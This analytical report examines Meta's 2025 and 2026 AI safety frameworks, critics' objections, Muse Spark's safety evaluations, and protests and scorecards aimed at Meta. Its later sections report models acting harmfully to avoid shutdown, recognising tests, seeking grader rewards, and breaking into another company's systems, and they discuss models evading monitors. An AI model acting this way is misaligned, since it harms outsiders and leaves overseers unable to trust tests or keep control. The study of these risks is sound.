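Meta said it evaluated Glimmer before release against the standards for open-weight models in its own safety framework, The Indian Express reported. Outsiders can't tell from that alone whether Meta tested a copy without safeguards, which was the main complaint about Llama 3.1.

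Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* provides some indirect evidence about Glimmer, which was distilled from Muse Spark. It covers tests of Muse Spark for chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. A distilled model is usually less capable than the original, so if Muse Spark couldn't do something dangerous, Glimmer probably can't either. But results that depended on Muse Spark's safeguards, or on Meta's control of the servers, don't carry over to a model that people run at home.

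The release of Muse Spark 1.2's weights in October 2026 is harder to judge. In August, while the model was still closed, Artificial Analysis scored it 57, far above Glimmer and Qwen3.6 27B. The marginal risk of releasing it depends on how it compares with the largest Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, particularly at hacking and biology. The open version's extra safety training should help with ordinary users, but anyone who downloads the model can undo that training. Whether the release was safe therefore depends on what the model can do without it.

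## Meta's safety frameworks of 2025 and 2026 and the objections to them

Much of the dispute over open weights was about whether Meta would notice that a model had become dangerous and then hold it back. Meta first published rules for doing so on 3 February 2025, a week before an AI summit in Paris, to keep a promise made at a summit in Seoul the previous May. It replaced them in April 2026, and the new version addresses more of the critics' objections than its milder wording suggests.

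### The 2025 rules

In the first document, the Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) started with six disasters it wanted to prevent and worked back to how a model could contribute to them. Three involved computers: a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, the automated discovery and exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular software, and widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. The other three involved weapons: people with low or moderate skill might obtain known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, experts might obtain high-impact biological weapons, and experts might develop new ones.

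An outcome had to meet four criteria to get on the list. It had to be "plausible", meaning that Meta could trace a causal path to it and simulate at least one scenario along the way. The harm had to be catastrophic. It also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause it at that scale or for that cost with existing tools. Its effects had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

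For each outcome, Meta wrote one or more threat scenarios, which describe an essential part of the route to the disaster, and listed skills that a model would need for them. In the fraud scenario, an AI carries out an entire scam, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than the same services cost on the black market. Testers would first check whether a model had the necessary skills and, if it did, investigate further. Meta would then assign the model to one of three levels:

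- Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" at least one threat scenario, and Meta can't remove that risk in the setting where it plans to use the model. Meta stops development.
- High: the model provides "significant uplift" towards a threat scenario but doesn't enable anyone to carry it out. Meta doesn't release it.
- Moderate: the model provides no significant uplift. Meta can release it.

A model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Meta set no numerical threshold for "significant uplift", saying that the science of testing was too weak to support one. It left the decision to senior staff advised by experts.

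Meta promised to pause development of a model rated critical while it tried to reduce the risk and looked for other barriers that would still prevent the disaster. If it found a barrier, it would write a new scenario that accounted for it and test the model again, which might lower the model's rating to high. If it found none, the pause would last until it had identified adequate safeguards. During the pause, only a few experts would have access to the model, and Meta would protect it from theft as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

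### Safety researchers who welcomed the framework

One reader in a forum discussion among safety researchers was very happy with the document because it made a stronger commitment against deploying dangerous capabilities than they had expected from Meta. Another wanted more companies to publish such frameworks, expecting them to become the basis for an auditing standard and eventually a law. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) commended the company for keeping its promise. It also called it refreshing that Meta, after campaigning so much for open-source AI, admitted some models might be too dangerous to release.

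Collman, Rogero and Brewer consider disaster the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence, but their review of five companies' frameworks, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, credits Meta with writing down a condition for stopping. They published it through MIRI, in a series of personal views that don't represent the organization.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who openly distrusted Meta, thought even a bad written policy was better than none because people can argue about it. He called the list of cyberattacks a good-faith effort. He was also pleasantly surprised that Meta intended to consider how each model would be released, and what tools attackers might add to it, when testing it.

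### "Uniquely enable" and "significant uplift"

Critics were most suspicious of the word "uniquely." The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Mowshowitz feared that Meta would ignore any danger that a competitor's model also posed, and in particular that it would point to a dangerous closed model to justify releasing an equally capable open one.

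Zach Stein-Perlman saw a similar loophole in the test for uplift. In the experiments Meta had in mind, people without the new model could still use textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". If an existing model was just as dangerous, the new one would show no uplift, and Meta could deploy it.

Comparing a model with its competitors is a reasonable way to judge its marginal risk. But a closed model may help an attacker much less than an open one with the same capabilities. Meta's definition did not distinguish between the two, which allowed for the argument Mowshowitz feared.

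The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model had to have all the skills needed for a scenario to trigger some of the safeguards, so one that helped with a single important step might escape them. This is true of the critical level but less clear at the high level, which included models that greatly improved performance on "key capabilities or tasks" without enabling the whole scenario. However, Meta designed its first round of tests to find out whether a model had every necessary skill, and it didn't guarantee further tests for a model that lacked one. A model could therefore give significant help with part of a scenario without anyone measuring that help.

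The forum reader who had praised the framework thought that, taken literally, it could also be extremely strict. If a scam now costs $1,000 per victim and a model reduces that to $900, the model uniquely enables the $900 scam, because no one could run it without the model. On that reading, nearly any saving would make a model critical, leaving none at the high level. Meta can't have intended this. But if a rule can cover either almost every model or almost none, its effect depends on the people applying it, and the people applying this one all worked for Meta.

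### Stopping development and guarding the model

Stein-Perlman doubted that Meta would ever have to stop development. A model was critical only if Meta couldn't remove the risk in the "proposed deployment context", and Meta could choose a narrower context. A model too dangerous to publish might look safe if only twenty employees could use it. Restricting access is sometimes a legitimate safeguard because it protects the public from criminals, but it does much less against someone who steals the weights or a model that causes harm on its own.

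Mowshowitz objected to the rule about remaining barriers. He argued that someone who can't build a weapon today for lack of equipment may be able to buy it in five years, and Meta can't recall a published model. This is a sound general argument about open weights, but the rule was less permissive than he suggested, because a model that moved down from critical to high risk would still be too dangerous to release under the framework.

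A forum commenter mocked the phrase "commercially practicable", writing that with such a disclaimer Meta could also promise a million-dollar cheque to anyone who asked. The disclaimer applied only to critical models. Meta promised to protect high-risk models against hacking and theft without mentioning cost, so its promise was firmer for the less dangerous models.

There may be an honest reason for this. A critical model would attract the most capable thieves, and Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that most technology companies couldn't keep Chinese spies out. However, a company doesn't have to keep a model it can't protect.

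### Missing risks and missing names

The framework dealt only with people misusing AI. The Center for AI Policy thought this strange at the start of 2025, when experts expected agents to be one of the year's main developments. Mowshowitz complained that it left out nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, and above all AI that does AI research. Meta mentioned automated research once, as something that might improve a model's other capabilities. Under the framework, a model that could design its own successor would therefore have mattered only if it made something like a cyberattack easier.

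Mowshowitz also claimed, wrongly, that the document had no section on governance. His complaint was still mostly fair, because the "Governance & transparency" section left the decision to release a model to "a leadership team" without naming any of its members or setting criteria for the decision.

He also objected to Meta's plan to weigh benefits against risks for any model below the critical level. Companies write these rules in advance because going ahead will be easy to justify once they have an exciting new product. A rule that a large enough benefit can outweigh provides little protection then.

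Collman, Rogero and Brewer criticized the requirement that a danger be "plausible". Meta would consider a route to disaster only if it could trace and simulate that route. They accepted that failing to find a route is some evidence that none exists, but thought Meta treated it as much more than that. Meta's own wording supports them. Meta wrote that if a model failed the test for a threat scenario, "we know that our model cannot be used to realize the catastrophic outcome". That follows only if every route to the outcome passes through the scenario and the test never misses anything.

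Suppose that 10 models in every 100 are dangerous and the tests catch 8 of them, with no false alarms. Then 92 models pass, and 2 of those are dangerous. Whether a risk of about 2 percent is acceptable depends on the size of the disaster, but Meta can't judge that without estimating how often its tests fail. Collman and colleagues found neither such estimates nor a process for producing them in any of the five frameworks. They wanted each company to estimate the total risk it was creating, including risks it hadn't thought of.

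Collman and colleagues think that estimating the risk from unknown dangers even to the nearest order of magnitude is useful, because a 20 percent chance of disaster calls for different decisions than a 0.2 percent chance. Meta could reply that any such number would be invented. Meta planned regular workshops to look for new dangers, which would make its list longer but wouldn't show how much was still missing.

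### Fourth place with 21 percent

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues), published in December 2025, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria that draw on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. In the revised text, Meta ranks fourth with 21 percent, above the median of 18. It is behind Anthropic with 34 percent, OpenAI with 33 and G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, with 24, and just ahead of Google DeepMind with 20. The researchers all worked for SaferAI, a nonprofit that had helped G42 write its framework.

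Meta had the highest risk modelling score of any company, 41 percent, because it published concrete threat scenarios. It scored 15 percent for governance, below the median of 20. The overall scores are low partly because the criteria are deliberately demanding. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from the other eleven would still score only 54 percent.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises without checking whether they were well designed or kept. A company can earn points for clear thresholds even if they are too high to stop anything, as Stein-Perlman suspected of Meta's thresholds for cyberattacks. His own scorecard, AI Lab Watch, looked at conduct more broadly and gave Meta 5 percent and DeepMind 20 percent. The Future of Life Institute also ranked DeepMind above Meta. Meta had explained its plans fairly well by the industry's low standards,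 but that is weak evidence that it was careful.

The Center for AI Policy had complained in February that no American law required Meta to follow its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that a California law, SB-53, now allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. Such fines are small compared with the more than $14 billion Meta paid for its share of Scale AI.

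### What changed in April 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the 2025 document on 7 April 2026, the day before the launch of Muse Spark. The main differences are these:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main test | "Uniquely enable" for critical, "significant uplift" for high | "Substantially contribute to" |
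| Action at critical | "Stop development" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Action at high | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| "Net new" | Impossible with existing tools and resources | Impossible with existing tools and resources but without general-purpose AI |
| Who decides | "A leadership team" | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Published evidence | Research papers and model cards | A preparedness report for each frontier release |
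| Security at critical | As far as "commercially practicable" | Same limit |

The new main test largely addresses the complaint about partial help. A model now counts as substantially contributing to a scenario if it is "a material factor", even if it isn't indispensable. The "uniquely enable" test remains only as a second way for a model to be classed as critical.

Meta also changed the baseline it uses to decide which dangers are net new. The baseline is now a world without general-purpose AI, so Meta can't exclude a danger because a competitor's chatbot already creates it. But Meta didn't change its definition of an uplift study, in which the comparison group still has access to "existing AI models". The changes therefore narrow the loophole Stein-Perlman described but don't completely close it.

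Meta's 2026 framework covers more models than its 2025 one. The 2025 glossary defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones, so Meta could have argued that the framework didn't apply to a model slightly behind its competitors. The 2026 framework covers any model that is likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier ones in a dangerous area, as well as any model trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations.

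Meta also answered another old complaint about its tests of Llama 3.1. It now promises to train a copy of a model for the dangerous task and see how capable the copy becomes before it publishes the model's weights. It will also assume that attackers can retrain the model when it judges its safeguards. The Center for AI Policy had asked for something very similar in 2024.

The "Stop development" rule and its replacement, "Develop with Mitigations", differ less than their names suggest. Under the old rule, Meta could resume work on a critical model once it had "identified" adequate safeguards. Under the new one, Meta can continue only after it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, which is a harder condition to meet. But Meta also dropped its explicit promise to pause while it investigates, and it now says development may proceed if catastrophic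 risks are "within acceptable levels", without defining "acceptable". It would have been easier for outsiders to check whether Meta had stopped development than whether it has met the new conditions.

Meta promises in the new framework to justify its changes in a log at the end, but the log lists them without giving reasons, so it doesn't show whether the critics had any influence. California's law could also explain the changes. It requires large developers to publish frameworks that cover models used inside the company, and Meta added reports on internal use in this version.

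### Loss of control and the people in charge

Meta defines loss of control much as its critics do, but counts only cases in which people can't feasibly regain control and the system could have a significant effect on the world. It tracks whether people can still judge a model before release and monitor it afterwards, and doesn't try to list the disasters that could result if they can't. People could lose the ability to judge models if AI research speeds up too much for testers to keep pace, or if models behave differently in tests than in real use. Monitoring could fail if a model disables its monitors or learns to evade them.

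Further testing begins when a model passes one of several checkpoints, such as reliably completing programming tasks that take a professional at least two hours. Testers then look for more serious abilities, including doing the work of a senior research engineer at Meta. Automated AI research, which Mowshowitz had found almost entirely missing, is now one of the main things Meta looks for.

Many critics' central fear is a model that copies itself to other computers, or gathers money and computing power for its own purposes. Meta still has no binding test for this and lists it among "emerging" dangers that need more research, along with nuclear and radiological weapons. Meta has no category for persuasion, except when it is used for fraud.

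Meta has partly answered Collman and colleagues. It now acknowledges that it can't claim to have anticipated every threat, and a model can count as critical if it introduces a new catastrophic risk that Meta can't adequately measure or bound. But somebody still has to notice such a risk, and Meta still gives no estimate of how often its tests miss one.

Naming two officers answers the complaint that nobody was responsible, but the officers aren't independent. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, runs the unit that builds the models and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta is also developing a procedure for employees to report violations anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The reports will go to an internal governance team and to both officers, so Wang will receive any report about his own decisions. Zuckerberg's promise in August 2026 that Meta's independent directors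 would approve its safety criteria addressed a weakness in this arrangement.

### A fraud model under both versions

Suppose Meta wants to publish the weights of a new model that is very good at "pig butchering", a scam in which a criminal spends weeks befriending someone online and then talks them into a fake investment. The model can write all the messages, but it can't create convincing accounts that get past a platform's checks, and it can't launder money.

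Suppose a gang spends $1,000 per victim, of which $700 goes on messages, $150 on accounts and $150 on moving the money. If the new model reduces the cost of messages to $50, the total falls to $350, a saving of 65 percent.

Under the 2025 framework, the model isn't critical because the scenario requires the scam to be automated from end to end. It could still be rated high, since a saving of 65 percent looks like significant uplift, and Meta would then have to keep it private. But the first round of tests might end the assessment early, because the model lacks two of the necessary skills. Meta could also compare it with an older open model that already writes the messages for $100. Gangs using that model spend $400 per victim, so the new one saves them only $50, or 12.5 percent. Meta could call that insignificant, rate the model moderate and publish the weights.

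The 2026 scenario covers automation of messages, account management "and/or" the movement of money, so automating the messages alone can count. Meta also measures the saving against what is possible without frontier AI, which excludes the older model from the comparison, so the saving is 65 percent again. The model is probably high risk, and Meta can release it only with safeguards that bring the risk back to moderate. Training it to refuse wouldn't be enough, because Meta must assume the gang can retrain it. Meta would probably have to keep the weights private.

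So the newer version is stricter in this case, despite its softer labels. Meta would still have some discretion, because the damage must amount to "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss" and the framework sets no dollar figure. For fraud, Meta tests only the abilities that its experts think would remove the biggest obstacles facing criminals. If the experts decide that gangs have plenty of people to write messages and struggle mainly with laundering money, the model could still pass.

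### Muse Spark's ratings

Muse Spark was the first model Meta assessed under the new rules. According to the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta rated the model's chemical and biological weapons risk as high before adding safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that the model would contribute to an attack. It rated the cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks as moderate or lower. After adding safeguards, including refusals and monitoring for users who keep trying, Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower in all three areas. It published the report on 28 April, twenty days after the launch, so outsiders couldn't examine its reasoning until people were already using the model.

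Meta's high rating for Muse Spark shows that the new baseline had some effect. Muse Spark scored 50 percent on a set of tests covering the practical obstacles to a biological attack, while an unnamed open model scored 56 percent. Both scored 92 percent on another set about the practical side of carrying out attacks. Under the 2025 wording, Meta could have argued that Muse Spark gave attackers little they didn't already have.

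Muse Spark's safeguards did much better than Meta's own rules required. Meta's example of an acceptable result was a system that refuses or safely answers at least 80 percent of the requests in a test about biological weapons, and 40 percent when someone is trying to trick it. If a fifth of dangerous requests got through and each attempt was independent, somebody who tried ten times would have an 89 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Muse Spark refused 98 percent of ordinary requests in that test, which lowers the chance to about 18 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, and Meta can ban a persistent user, but 80 percent would still be a weak standard.

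Muse Spark came much closer to the limit on another test, which puts a model in a simulated job and checks whether it will do something harmful, for instance to avoid being shut down. It acted harmfully in 47.7 percent of cases, while the versions of GPT and Claude that Meta tested for comparison never did. The framework gives anything up to 50 percent as an example of an acceptable result. Meta published that limit one day before launching Muse Spark. A limit set by someone who hadn't seen the result would be more convincing, though nothing shows that Meta chose the number to fit the model.

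### Apollo Research's finding

Meta gave Muse Spark to Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against the people in charge of them. Apollo looked for behaviors including sabotage, attempts to escape and deliberate underperformance. In *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo reported that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that it was being tested, that Apollo had observed up to that point. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only while the test lasts.

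Meta disclosed the finding in its own report and investigated it. In 3 of 20 evaluations, it found evidence that awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, but none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch. Suspicion of a test appeared in the model's output for 19.8 percent of samples from public benchmarks and only 2.0 percent from Meta's private ones. This gap suggests that the training data included the public tests or similar ones, and it is a good reason to rely more on private tests.

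These figures count only the cases in which the model stated its suspicion, and a model could recognize a test without mentioning it. Meta acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole assessment look credible, and that behavioural testing alone can't rule this out. Meta saw little sign that Muse Spark could do this. Still, Apollo's finding is an early sign of a problem that Meta's framework lists under loss of control, in which a model's test results don't predict its behaviour in use.

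The finding also makes later improvements harder to interpret. By July, the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, took harmful actions in only 1.1 percent of cases in the simulated job, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The model may have become much safer, or it may have become better at giving testers what they want. Apollo Research raised the same question about AI models in general that month, reporting that companies' training methods make models more inclined to seek whatever they believe the grader rewards.

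### When Meta has to update its reports

Muse Spark 1.1 was also much better at hacking. It solved 92.9 percent of the problems in a standard set of hacking exercises on the first attempt, up from 65.4 percent for the April version. It remained poor at the most realistic attacks, succeeding in 0.5 percent of attempts on one test. Three months after rating the original model's cybersecurity risk moderate or lower, Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for the new version before safeguards. It added safeguards for outside developers, who could now build the model into their own software, and again rated the remaining risk moderate or lower.

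In August 2026 it emerged that Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems during testing. Meta had promised to update a model's report promptly if events materially changed its risk assessment, and the first example it gave was the model's involvement in "a major incident". The evaluation report is dated 9 July, and it is unclear whether Meta has revised it since the disclosure. Meta could argue that the incident wasn't major or didn't change its assessment, because the framework leaves both judgements to the company.

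An update would be useful even if Meta kept the same ratings. Most of the safeguards in the July report deal with people who ask the model for help with an attack. They might not stop a model that breaks into a computer while working on a legitimate task, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. In an update, Meta could explain which safeguard failed, or whether the testers had switched the safeguards off.

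Meta also gave moving a model from a closed deployment to an open release as an example of an event that calls for an update. It made such a move in October 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In April, Meta had not tested what the original Muse Spark could do after malicious retraining, because no outsider had its weights. It had also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help experts develop new biological weapons. The refusals and monitoring that lowered the original model's rating from high to moderate don't protect an open model. Under its own rules, Meta therefore needed evidence that Muse Spark 1.2 would remain at moderate risk after a capable attacker had retrained it.

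## Protests, letters and scorecards aimed at Meta

In its 2026 framework, Meta met several of its critics' demands without explaining why, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the critics had any effect. The same difficulty arises with every campaign against Meta. A campaign has traction if it causes the company to change its conduct, and establishing that would require knowing what Meta would have done without the criticism.

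Campaigners often point to results that are easier to see. There are four of these, and they are worth keeping apart:

- Press coverage: journalists report the criticism.
- A company reply: the company responds to the critics, publicly or privately.
- A policy on paper: the company publishes a rule or a promise on the subject.
- Changed conduct: the company does something different, such as delaying a release or running a test that it used to skip.

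A change in a company's behavior counts as traction only if the criticism caused it. Suppose campaigners ask a company to test its models for biological risks. A newspaper covers the campaign, a spokesman responds, and the company publishes a testing policy, then runs the tests a year later. If the company's insurer had already insisted on those tests, the campaign had no traction. Criticism can also have traction that outsiders never see. For example, an executive might read a critical blog post and postpone a release without telling anyone why.

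Outsiders therefore have to judge a campaign's influence from indirect evidence. The evidence is stronger if the company made a specific change soon after the campaigners asked for it, and nobody else was asking for it. It also helps if the company says why it acted, although a company has reasons to present a forced change as its own idea.

### The senators' letter

In June 2023 the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg to challenge Meta over the LLaMA leak. They were worried about spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and didn't mention extinction or loss of control.

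Meta had offered LLaMA's weights only to approved researchers, but the senators thought it should have known the weights would spread. They said the company appeared not to have meaningfully assessed that risk. For example, they described a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be somebody's son and begs for money. ChatGPT refused to write it and LLaMA complied. The example showed that Meta had done little to restrict the model, although a fraudster could easily write one such note without it. The senators also accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few large companies from dominating the field.

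The senators ended the letter with nine questions and gave Meta nine days to answer. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, what Meta had done to prevent a leak, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers. They also asked whether Meta had any guidelines for when to withhold a model from the public, for example because it was highly capable at particular tasks. Meta published such guidelines twenty months later, in the Frontier AI Framework, to keep the promise it had made in Seoul.

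No written answer from Meta is publicly known, though the company may have sent one privately. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak*, but told staff that week that Meta remained committed to an "open science-based approach" to AI research. The following week, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* cited a report that the company was preparing a version of LLaMA for businesses. Meta released it as Llama 2 on 18 July, six weeks after the letter.

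The senators had asked whether Meta was reconsidering its approach, and Meta went on to give its next model to far more people. This isn't evidence that the letter backfired, because Meta was following a course it had already announced. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) had reported in March that the company would continue its open research despite the leak.

Some AI researchers thought the senators were wrong to target Meta. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI lab, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models and that its release was not an unacceptable risk. He also made an early form of the marginal-risk argument, saying that withholding LLaMA wouldn't have made much difference because a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst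 at the R Street Institute, was more worried about the letter itself. He thought its implied "or else" could frighten companies away from open models even if Congress passed no law.

Thierer's comment suggests how such a letter might work even if nobody answers it. If the letter influenced Meta, the effect was most likely on the documentation released with Llama 2. The senators had asked for public documentation like OpenAI's system card for GPT-4. At a hearing on 25 July, a week after the Llama 2 release, Blumenthal recalled the letter and said that the second version had more documentation of its safety work than the first, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He added that business decisions might still be driving the company's agenda.

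Meta did improve its documentation, as the senators had asked. But it had been training Llama 2 since January and intended the model for commercial use, including a chatbot version that needed safety training in any case. Six weeks was enough time to add pages to the report, but not to do most of the work described in it. At most, the letter probably influenced how much of that work Meta chose to publish.

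Three witnesses at the hearing, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, supported the senators' general concern. Russell compared a company that publishes dangerous software to one that sells enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to put too much in one place. He said that if somebody made a bomb, nobody would think the label absolved the seller.

Amodei was milder, telling the senators that the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited" and that, considering only those models, he wasn't sure he had an objection. He feared what would happen if companies kept releasing larger ones, and he wanted supporters of open release to find ways to make safeguards harder to remove. LeCun now cites this testimony as evidence of a long campaign against open models.

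### The protest at Meta's office

Holly Elmore held her protest on Friday, 29 September 2023, ten weeks after Llama 2 came out. Her announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)* (Elmore, 2023), asked Meta to stop publishing weights, to take the risks of AI seriously, and to take responsibility for harm caused by its AIs. Only the first request is easy to check. Meta could say that it already took the risks seriously, and that would be hard to disprove.

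The organizers used the term "irreversible proliferation" for the problem that Meta can't recall a model once it is published. insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) carried the press notice, in which Elmore said that AI should be regulated like medicines and aircraft, so that it is safe before release. She objected to LeCun's view that good AIs would defeat bad ones, calling it "a Wild West where my good AI fights your bad AI".

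It isn't clear how many people came to the Meta protest. An often-repeated figure of 30 to 40 is for a different protest, which PauseAI held in San Francisco three weeks later to demand a pause in AI development. An attendee gave that estimate in the forum thread *TOMORROW*, adding that they already knew about 80 percent of the participants from the local AI safety scene and the communities around it. The Meta protest was probably small too. Even a later London march by PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, peaked at only about 300 people, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

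The protest got more attention than its likely size would suggest. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum and DailyAI both reported on it the following week; beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI* excerpts the IEEE Spectrum article. Both outlets used the organizers' phrase "irreversible proliferation" and immediately gave the opposing argument that people need openness to trust AI. In *TOMORROW*, the organizer said the coverage had been good and that each protest cost only about $2,000, not counting her own salary. The attendee replied that counting the participants' time would raise the cost of the October event to over $10,000.

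The protest clearly achieved only one of the four results, press coverage. Meta isn't known to have responded, and it published no policy on dangerous models for another sixteen months. It released the weights of Llama 3 in April 2024 and of the much larger Llama 3.1 that July, when Zuckerberg also promised more. Muse Spark, the closed model that would have satisfied Elmore's first demand, came two and a half years after the protest. By then, Meta had many other reasons to change its policy.

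### The dispute over whether to protest

Elmore's announcement started an argument among people who mostly shared her fears, some of whom thought a protest was the wrong approach to this issue. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, distinguished between causes that almost everyone supports but few people notice and causes on which people disagree. The commenter argued that attention helps a neglected cause because people will support it once they notice it. When people disagree, a protest may only show that the protesters are louder than their opponents. The commenter thought the danger of AI was still contested in 2023.

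Elmore answered that it was contested mainly on LessWrong and in the technology industry, while polls showed that the public wanted to slow AI down and regulate it. She had a point, but polls about slowing AI are weak evidence of what people think about sharing weights, since someone can want a slower AI industry and still like the idea of a company giving its software away. Elmore herself said that the public didn't understand the risks of sharing weights, so she thought media attention would help.

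The same commenter worried that a protest outside Meta would draw attention to its practice of releasing models to everybody, which looks generous to the public and to many programmers. The commenter thought the protest might also make OpenAI, which was building more powerful models and sharing less, look responsible by comparison.

Another objection was to the announcement's opening claim that Meta's models were "fundamentally unsafe". A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought current models were nowhere near as dangerous as the systems most safety researchers worried about, and that Elmore should say she was protesting against Meta's policy because of what future models could do. The critic argued that if campaigners called every model unsafe, then in five or ten years people would dismiss proposals about extinction by pointing to earlier warnings that had proved false.

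Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that later releases would be worse. But the critic had reason to be uneasy about the press notice, which moved quickly from phishing and pornography to help with biological attacks. A reader could easily have concluded that Llama 2 was an immediate and extremely serious danger. Later studies with a comparison group found no significant effect from models of that period on planning a biological attack. The critic was right about the models, and a campaigner who had criticized only the release policy would not have had to retract anything.

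A former animal-welfare campaigner defended Elmore's wording, saying that in their experience the public doesn't notice the difference between an unsafe model and an unsafe policy on models. People remember that the company is doing something bad, and that is enough to create pressure. The campaigner said precision matters later, when campaigners negotiate with the company or help to draft a law. Others pointed out that climate protesters exaggerate without discrediting climate scientists. This defence is plausible for the general public, but Meta's staff and legislators' advisers, the people who could have changed the policy, do notice such differences.

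One of Elmore's charges was that Meta was taking advantage of the open-source community's goodwill, because its licence doesn't meet the usual definition of open source. The critic noted that Meta could have answered this complaint by making its models more open, which would have defeated the purpose of the protest. Elmore agreed that the point was confusing and removed it from the announcement.

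Her critics also pointed out that Meta had published a version of Llama 2 with no safety training, so nobody needed to remove any from it. Elmore hadn't known this and promised to add it where she could, and the press notice mentions it. There is much better evidence that the critics influenced Elmore than that the protesters influenced Meta, because the critics made specific requests and Elmore made the changes within days and explained why.

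Some safety supporters disliked protests in general. In *TOMORROW*, one called them a "symmetric weapon", meaning that they work as well for a bad cause as for a good one, and complained that they lock a movement into positions it may later need to abandon. Another participant replied that a lack of protests also affects how people see the risk, because if researchers say that AI might kill everyone but none of them seems angry, people will reasonably assume that the danger is distant or academic.

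Elmore came to agree with part of the criticism. She described the Meta protest as something of an experiment and wrote that the message about weights had been harder to get across than she expected, even to knowledgeable people. A listener has to learn what weights are, why safeguards can be removed, and why releasing a harmless model now matters for later models. A call to pause AI development needs much less explanation, and people can support it for very different reasons, from lost jobs to extinction. She said she would probably focus her next several events on a pause, and the October protest did focus on one.

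### How the AI Safety Index grades Meta

A scorecard avoids some of these problems because it can include requests for a dozen technical changes, too many for a protest banner. Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, which gave Meta 5 percent, took this approach, but its last major update came in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute has continued its own index. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies.

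The institute's staff collect evidence on each company, mostly from its own publications, but also from news reports, safety benchmarks and survey answers. They sort it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and existential safety. For the 2026 edition, seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the grades to numbers on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0, and averages them within each area and then across all six.

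Meta's grade is an average, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. A company given two Cs and two Fs gets a D, the same as one given four Ds.

Meta's results so far are as follows:

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Meta's grade | Meta's score | Meta's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | F | 0.65 | 6th |
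| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | D | 1.06 | 5th |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | D | 1.10 | 6th |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | D+ | 1.32 | 4th |

Meta's rise from sixth to fourth in 2026 overstates its progress. Its score rose by 0.22, less than the usual gap between a D and a D+. Its old score of 1.10 would still have put it fourth, because xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, which had been ahead of Meta, fell to 0.65 and 0.88.

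Still, Meta was the only company whose grade rose in that edition, while four others fell, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more generous. They credited Meta for a more detailed safety framework and for paying outsiders to find flaws related to catastrophic risk. The panel had one new member, and the institute had added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. Such changes can move a score by a few hundredths even if no company changes what it does, but they don't obviously favour Meta.

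The institute itself campaigns against superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company can lose credit for disagreeing with the institute on this. Russell, who spent years arguing with LeCun, is one of the reviewers. The institute leaves the grades to the reviewers and publishes the evidence they were given, so readers can check it.

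### Why a better grade doesn't show that grading worked

The grades measure companies' written policies much better than their conduct. The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. One of the six areas, risk assessment, covers tests that companies have carried out, but even there the reviewers mostly depend on the companies' descriptions. A company can therefore improve its grade by writing down what it already does, which is useful to outsiders but doesn't make its models any safer.

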